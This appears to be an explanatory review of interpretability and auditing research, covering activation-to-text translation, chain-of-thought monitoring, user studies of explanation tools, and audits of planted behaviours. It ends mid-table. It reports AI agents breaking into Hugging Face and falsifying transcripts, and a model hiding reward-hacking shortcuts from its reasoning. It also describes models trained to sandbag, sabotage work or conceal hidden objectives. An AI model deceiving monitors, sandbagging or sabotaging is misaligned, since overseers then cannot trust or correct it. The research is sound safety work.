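Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation ĥ close to the original h, and researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

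1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped Anthropic solve a problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Translations of the model's activations described an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the response had not.

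In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether translating a model's activations into text reveals information that the model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the original document, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read only the documents. Translating activations is therefore more useful for questions about the model that produced them, and developers with a question about a document may do better to give the document to a stronger model.

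The translations can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of one that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. A developer can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and they try to confirm what they find with other methods.

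Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true, as Šekrst and Geld argue, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the verbaliser wrote "red bicycle" whenever an applicant did seasonal work, and the reconstructor learned the code, the pair would recover the activation perfectly from a false description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs consistently developed private codes like this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers. Anthropic reduces the risk by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for moving too far from that style.

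More training doesn't necessarily help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved over the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500 the texts had become less informative about a book's period and about the techniques used to answer maths problems, although reconstruction was still improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the texts more accurate, but when the researchers used this reward throughout, the texts became vague.

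Translation also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Activation oracles are a related tool that lets a developer ask a specific question. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction was. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach and identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. A developer can check the reading by changing these concepts and observing the effect.

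### Do these tools improve predictions?

If a tool shows why a model behaved as it did, it should help people predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave AI agents a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or translated activations.

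None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models under study, with agents from any of three companies. The researchers also could not get better results by adjusting the instructions and settings. The agents used the tools and sometimes benefited, but in other cases the output misled them or left out important information.

One reason may be that the tools seldom connect a cause with its effect. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour. But when a change did alter the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the translated activations in only 0.6% of cases.

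The same tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, though these may be easier to detect than behaviours that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read activations, so their result isn't evidence against interventions that change them. The result does mean that developers should treat a feature label or a translated activation as a hypothesis to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that making these tools clearly useful to automated investigators remains an open problem.

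### A change of priorities

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it could measure progress.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by splitting the model into components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team doesn't consider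 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is more credible because Anthropic developed the translation method and has a reason to promote it.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for why individual neurons looked so confusing. One piece of evidence is InceptionV1, an early image model in which researchers found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, developers could study neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and interpreting single neurons does not by itself explain how billions of weights produce an answer.

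### What a model's written reasoning can tell a developer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and developers can read it without white-box access if the provider makes it available. The lender's developer might find the line "works summers only, so income is unstable" and have a likely explanation within seconds.

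Written reasoning can also give early warning of serious problems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and the evaluator METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

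A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, even when nobody has tampered with it. Karvonen and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from that text.

Training can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run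 where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was cheating less. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

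If a model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one. This evidence may become even weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

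### Use outside AI laboratories

Any company with an open-weight model and enough computing power can use the methods that read activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays, combined sparse autoencoders and probes to monitor AI agents that use software tools. An agent might skip a necessary check or take an action whose consequences become clear only afterwards, and ordinary logs record these problems too late. The analysts trained their probes on records of agents completing multi-step tasks and applied the method to two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

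*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the system as a research setup that flags when an agent is about to do something risky. It therefore shows what a bank can build, but isn't evidence that such monitors already protect customers.

A monitor of this kind has to be very accurate if risky actions are rare. Suppose the lender's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are risky, and a probe catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probe would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Staff who find that about 11 out of 12 alarms are false may stop checking them. The lender could have each alarm trigger a second automatic check, and involve a person only if that check also finds a problem.

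### Working without the weights

A developer who can only send prompts to a model can still test what causes its behavior by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in one of 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the error, and the researchers could find this without looking at the model's activations. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

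The lender's developer could do the same with the letter from South, again collecting 30 summaries of each version because a language model's answers vary. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the letter | Summaries that mention unstable income |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 |
| Address changed to North | 23 of 30 |
| Sentence about a summer job removed | 2 of 30 |

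For this letter, the sentence about the summer job is the cause. The address makes almost no difference, even if a probe could have detected the applicant's district in the activations. The developer could then tell the model not to draw conclusions about income from seasonal work, and rerun the test on other letters.

Each version should change only one thing. If the developer had removed the whole paragraph about work, the result would not show which sentence mattered. Another language model can suggest which changes to test, as one did in Karvonen and colleagues' investigations.

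A developer can practise the other methods on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its translation code and trained verbalisers for several such models, along with a browser demonstration. The findings may suggest changes to try on the model the lender uses, but they are not evidence about how that model works.

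## Do developers use interpretability tools correctly?

A correct chart can still mislead a developer who doesn't know what it measures or who sees something odd in it and doesn't ask why. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports how often this happened when data scientists used two popular tools on data with known faults.

### Eleven data scientists and six problems

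The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise for eleven data scientists. Each participant got 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, a set of charts and a short tutorial on reading them. Six worked with a GAM, whose curves they could read directly, and five with boosted trees and SHAP.

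| Problem | In the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Weekly working hours fell into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
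| Outdated data | Participants had to say whether the model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Participants had to suggest improvements from 20 misclassified people, which they could not do effectively | 8 of 11 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more tests, as noticing a problem, but they report that participants still noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. The last two problems were probably the easiest, because the questions hinted at them. Participants noticed the other four, which were hidden in the data, in only 11 of 44 possible cases. A lender that requires its developers to find four of five planted patterns is therefore setting a demanding test.

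The participants didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The fault in the age data illustrates the task. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 people, 2,400 of them high earners. Of the 250 people aged 38, 75 (30%) are high earners. If someone enters 38 as the age of 240 other high earners, the share of high earners at that age rises to about 64%. The model then learns that being 38 predicts a high income, and its charts show a spike at that age.

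The charts showed the model's behavior accurately, so participants could have found the error in the data by asking why one year of age mattered so much. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence ratings. But because the test used the same faulty data, it could only confirm that the model had learned what was in that data.

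Two participants underused the tools. One stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out what its scores meant.

### Charts that made no sense

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Two groups saw the real charts, from either the GAM or SHAP. The other two saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

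People using the GAM answered more questions about the charts correctly than people using SHAP, whether the charts were real or rearranged. The GAM users were also more confident that they understood the charts and found the task less demanding.

The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially those using the GAM. But people who saw these charts were about as confident in the explanations as people who saw the real ones. They should have doubted the explanations rather than the model, because the researchers had falsified only the charts.

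Few people in any group explicitly said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. About two-thirds rated the model highly for readiness to deploy, and the rearranged charts made no significant difference to these ratings. Some people came up with explanations to fit what they saw. One person with a rearranged SHAP chart listed education, marriage and race as signs of a high income and concluded that this made sense.

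Many participants could read values off a chart without knowing what the values meant. When the researchers asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% described it accurately for charts explaining individual predictions, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two chart types. About half did not understand the axis at all and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), and the researchers had not planned the comparisons. There were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, and another with four years' experience saw no red flags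 in a rearranged chart.

The survey took about 44 minutes on average and, unlike at work, participants could not explore the data themselves. The GAM and SHAP groups also worked with different models, so the difference between them may not be due to the tool alone. Most importantly, nobody worked without a tool, so the study cannot show whether the charts did more good than harm.

### A partial replication at a bank

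In the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran a similar exercise with ten participants at the bank ING, using home-equity loan data. Nine noticed the spike from filled-in values, compared with four of eleven in the original study. But only one noticed the duplicate categories, and two noticed the redundant inputs.

The participants at ING were also much less willing to deploy the model, rating the likelihood at 2.85 out of 7 on average. Some thought its accuracy was too low, and several wanted to ask business colleagues whether the explanations made sense. None gave a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, though some of the original participants had.

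Participants who noticed the spike did not always act on it. One participant called it interesting, wondered aloud why it was there, and then gave the highest ratings for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Baghele calls this disuse and found it in half the participants.

Ten people are too few to show why the results differed. The participants at ING answered aloud, so they may have made passing remarks that they would not have typed. They may also have been more careful because credit data was closer to their work. But the results suggest that overconfidence and eagerness to deploy depend on the setting.

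### Do ready-made charts help?

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the comparison missing from the 2020 study. They gave 119 practitioners the same income data with two of the faults (the filled-in ages and the redundant education input) and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which input to remove.

A control group had an ordinary notebook (a document that combines code and its results), with links and hints but no ready-made explanations. Two groups got finished charts from a GAM or SHAP. Two more got interactive dashboards, where users can change a person's details and see the effect on the prediction.

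| Group | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (GAM) | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool (SHAP) | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

The results for the tools are even worse than they look, because random guessing would average 40%. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

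The experiment clearly shows that people with tools answered quickly and badly, but the reason is less clear. The researchers explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. This fits participants' comments that the charts agreed with common sense, but their answers are weaker evidence for it. People with SHAP charts chose an option the researchers had classed as plausible 55% of the time. Three of the five options were in that class, so random guessing would have produced 60%.

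The finding also doesn't show that developers are better off without explanations. People with the ordinary notebook could produce explanations by writing code, and one of their hints contained a chart that the other groups saw automatically. The notebook users also read more documentation and wrote more code than the others. The finding therefore counts only against charts that people get without any work. Effort isn't enough by itself either, since the dashboards took at least as much effort to use as the notebook, and their users did no better than people with finished charts.

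In this experiment, experience made people slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a quick look at the chart suggested, but it did not stop them from settling for a plausible answer. People who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately. The two findings are compatible, because someone can read a value correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

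Participants received a $25 gift card regardless of how well they did, and their answers had no real consequences. Developers building a model for real loan decisions might work more carefully.

### When a visible formula hides a mistake

A model that people can read may also distract them from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. For nearly every apartment, the two versions of the model predicted the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

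People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed that output no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although most people would have done better to follow the model's output.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, and neither accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the figure could have helped them spot the problem.

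The likely reason is that the formula took up their attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants shown the formula in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

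These participants were not developers, and a data scientist may find a formula with eight inputs easy to understand. But a similar problem could affect the lender's loan officers. An officer who is busy adding up points may not consider whether a debt of €100,000 is a typing error. The lender could have the system flag unusual applications and ask officers for their own judgment before showing them the score.

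### Can people tell that a model is faulty?

Developers often use explanations to check whether a model relies on something irrelevant. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classification models. The testers saw photos of dogs, the model's predicted breed, and a saliency map that highlighted the pixels behind the prediction. They then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether the company should sell the model.

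Testers rejected models with scrambled weights or wrongly labelled training data, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because of the maps. One model had learned to rely on the background of the photos. Most testers said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Its median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model.

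The researchers note that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the labels. Many people can recognise a dog's breed, but few testers could tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. Testers might pay more attention to an explanation when they can't check the answer themselves.

A second study tested what happens when nobody knows which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the other group nothing. Participants then saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

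- SmoothGrad, a type of saliency map
- TCAV, which measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user names, such as stripes
- a ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. People who saw only predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5, and people with explanations gave it a median of 3, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

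The researchers also tested the explanations without human participants. In one test, a model that estimated children's bone age from X-rays had learned to rely on a hospital's tag. The saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but a developer who looked only at X-rays without the tag would have seen little sign of the fault in most of the maps. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that a sound model was faulty. When the irrelevant signal was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal it.

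*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults of this kind, and proposes another way to measure their effectiveness. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because an explanation can contain enough information to expose a fault that the people looking at it still miss, as most of the eleven data scientists missed the spike at 38.

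These findings weaken one argument for interpretability. Doctors reading the pneumonia model could find the rule that asthma lowers risk because it was written in plain words. A saliency map only highlights pixels, and its reader has to guess what they mean. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who already suspect a particular fault to run the explanation method on inputs that contain the suspected signal.

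### What about newer tools and AI assistants?

Most of this evidence predates 2025, and developers can now ask an AI assistant to explain a SHAP chart in words. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that tests whether such an assistant helps developers find more faults, and no larger replication of the 2020 study.

The closest evidence comes from Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They used language models to turn SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts, which had been rated clear and plausible in earlier tests. They then gave readers five tasks, including estimating how far off a forecast was. On that task, readers with the SHAP values and the model's overall error rates were right 41.7% of the time. Those who also had the text were right 39.2% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

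The text explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't improve their accuracy on any of the five tasks. The increase in confidence seemed to depend on having an explanation, not on its content. When the forecasting model received data unlike its training data, readers with an explanation appeared less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a bad prediction sound sensible.

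The experiments used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for readers without technical training. Both are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results don't show how developers would respond, but they are a reason to test AI-written explanations on developers before relying on them. An assistant that can also inspect the data might do better, because it could look up why so many high earners are 38.

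More detail can also win support for a model that doesn't deserve it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) compared three levels of explanation among 83 people recruited online. The fullest version added charts of a candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, and this kind of detail led to unjustified support for discriminatory models. These participants were not a sample of developers either, but a supplier could use the same kind of detail to impress a developer who is choosing a model.

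### Why do people misread the tools?

Four explanations seem likely: developers lack statistical knowledge, the charts are misleading, people trust popular tools, and companies press developers to release models quickly. The studies support some of these much more strongly than others.

The evidence is strongest for the charts. In the 2020 survey, how well people read the charts depended on whether they were randomly assigned the GAM or SHAP, although the underlying models also differed. Participants in the earlier exercise complained that numbers lacked context and that scales changed between charts. Even experts can misread an unfamiliar display. In a trial of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that charts how inputs interact, all participants had a lot of machine learning experience, but one took "uncertainty" to mean the model's uncertainty about its prediction, which the chart did not show. In the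 apartment experiments, a short note about an unusual case changed people's judgments without teaching them any statistics.

Lack of knowledge clearly contributes to these mistakes, since so few people could say what a SHAP or GAM score represents. But knowledge seems to prevent only some of them. In the 2024 experiment, people who understood their tools better were less likely to choose the wrong answer that a chart suggested at first glance, but just as likely to settle for a plausible answer. None of these studies trained people and then retested them, so they can't show how much training would help.

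Only a few remarks from participants suggest that developers trust tools because they are popular. One of the eleven data scientists reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but trusted them partly because SHAP was popular. Nobody at ING reasoned this way, and no study varied a tool's reputation. Researchers could easily do this by showing two groups the same charts, labeled as SHAP for one group and with an invented name for the other.

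None of the studies measured pressure to release a model. Most participants in the 2020 survey were willing to deploy one even though they had no deadline and no manager or customer pushing them, so pressure is not needed to explain that result. Pressure could still make developers more willing to deploy a faulty model at work, where investigating a strange spike may delay a release. But unlike the survey participants, developers at work have to live with the consequences of a faulty model.

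## How is a model audited, and does looking inside it help?

The developers in these experiments missed faults that nobody had tried to hide. An auditor often checks a model that someone else built, and the builder may prefer that some faults stay hidden. How much outsiders can trust an audit depends partly on who carried it out.

### Internal, contracted and independent audits

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the auditing field, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. The company's own staff conduct first-party (internal) audits, its contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contract with the company conduct third-party (independent) audits.

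Internal teams usually have the best access to a model and the best chance of getting faults fixed, but companies seldom publish what they find. In one case that became public, an internal review at Amazon found that its recruitment tool discriminated against women. An internal audit that reports a fault is fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing one. If the audit reports no faults, outsiders have no independent evidence that it is right.

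Contractors may get nearly as much access, but the client can influence what they examine and publish. Researchers hired by pymetrics, which screens job candidates, read its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their full method and results, so outsiders could check the study. Other researchers objected when pymetrics marketed this as a third-party audit, because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, which also screens candidates, hired a firm that reviewed its documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring people to accept a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

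Independent auditors, such as the journalists who examined COMPAS, can publish what they like but often see only a system's behaviour. They can show that a system makes more mistakes about one group but may be unable to find out why. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa defines AI audits as work done without direct access to a system's internals, which would exclude most internal audits.

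Publications do not all use these labels the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third-party" for outside auditors with deep access to confidential information, even if the company pays them. By the definitions above, those auditors are contractors. Readers of an audit report should therefore check who paid for it and who could change the text.

### An audit of the loan model

Suppose the lender has replaced its points formula with boosted trees that use a hundred inputs. Postcode is not one of them, and the lender says the model treats applicants from North and South alike. It agrees to let an outside auditor check. (The results below are invented.)

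The auditor first defines the claim to be tested. The claim that a lending model treats applicants from two districts, North and South, "alike" could mean several things. If 91% of applicants from North would repay and 80% of those from South would, a model that makes no mistakes approves the two groups at those different rates. The auditor decides to test whether, among people who would repay, the model refuses the same share from each district, to within 3 percentage points. An unskilled auditor might calculate a dozen measures first and then pick the most striking one.

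**2. Obtain access.** The auditor needs a working copy of the model, the training code, and the loan records with postcodes. The auditor also needs to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Because the lender may be using a different version of the model from the one it supplied, the auditor runs 200 recent applications through the copy and compares the scores with those in the lender's files.

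**3. Check the data.** The loan records cover only 150 borrowers from South, mostly from the year the factory closed, so they may make South look riskier than it is now. They are also not a fair sample of applicants, because they leave out everyone loan officers refused, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

**4. Compare errors across groups.** Testing the model on the borrowers it was trained on would overstate its accuracy. The auditor instead splits the records into five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The five models tested this way are similar to the lender's model but not identical to it.

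| District | Borrowers who repaid | Wrongly refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| South | 120 | 30 | 25% |

The records include so few borrowers from South that the true share there could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 33%, but even 18% is well outside the 3-point limit. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, because these borrowers make up 1.5% of the records and hardly affect the total.

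**5. The auditor uses a tool to form a hypothesis.** Since postcode is not an input, other inputs must account for the gap. The auditor runs SHAP on the 30 people from South, using borrowers from North who repaid as the comparison group. For most of the 30, the input that lowers the score most is the number of months in their current job. Perhaps many people who lost their factory jobs had only just found new ones when they borrowed, and then defaulted, so the model lowers the score for any recent job change. It would be a mistake to report the SHAP chart as proof of the cause.

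**6. Confirmation.** The auditor changes each person's months in the job to the average for North, leaves everything else the same, and reruns the models. They now approve 21 of the 30. A similar change to an input that SHAP ranked low leads to only two approvals. So months in the job affects these decisions, but this doesn't show that the factory closure is the reason.

To test that, the auditor retrains the models without the loans from the closure year. They now wrongly refuse 17 of the 120 people, or 14%, so that year seems to explain most of the gap but not all of it. The change from a single retraining could be due to chance, which an inexperienced auditor might miss, so the auditor repeats the training with different random settings. The models wrongly refuse between 14 and 20 people without those loans, compared with 27 to 33 with them.

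**7. Record what was not tested.** The auditor did not examine the fraud filter, the loan officers' power to overrule the model, or differences between age groups. If the report left this out, readers might assume the auditor had checked them and found no problems. Findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds. The loan audit would need repeating whenever the lender retrains its model.

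**8. Report.** The report gives the claim, the 3-point limit, the access, the results and the gaps. The lender may correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The finding that the models wrongly refused 25% of reliable borrowers from South and 10% of those from North is harder for the lender to deny than a vague statement that the model is "biased". Diakopoulos (2026) argues more generally in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a company has less room to dispute an audit's implications if it can't attack the quality of the information.

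In this audit, comparing errors revealed the problem, and SHAP only helped to explain it. The auditor could have found the job input without SHAP by varying each of the hundred inputs in turn. Nobody can list every prompt worth trying on a language model, so a tool that suggests where to look could be much more valuable there.

### Can people find a behaviour that someone has hidden?

Researchers test auditing methods on language models by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. A well-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

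*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built an open replica of this model. They trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, and used preference training, which rewards one answer over another, to stop it from revealing the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the original model found the objective. The techniques used included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

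This shows that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model was trained to conceal. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Teams also differ in skill, so it is hard to tell how much a tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it near-impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

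Auditors did badly in a harder game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team at UK AISI prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes designed to detect signs of deception. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered false alarms.

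The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more confidently for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

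Auditors did much better when the models had no training in concealment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher, helped by an AI auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

The agent's overall report and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised them. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

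### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat the same audit many times from the same starting point, which human teams can't do. Anthropic gave an agent chat access to the model from Marks and colleagues' game, along with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

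Anthropic also built agents for narrower tasks. One writes tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and 88% of its attempts produced tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another looks for worrying behaviour in hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to review many transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool of this type, elicited deception and other misaligned behaviours from a group of 14 advanced models.

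Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

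| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
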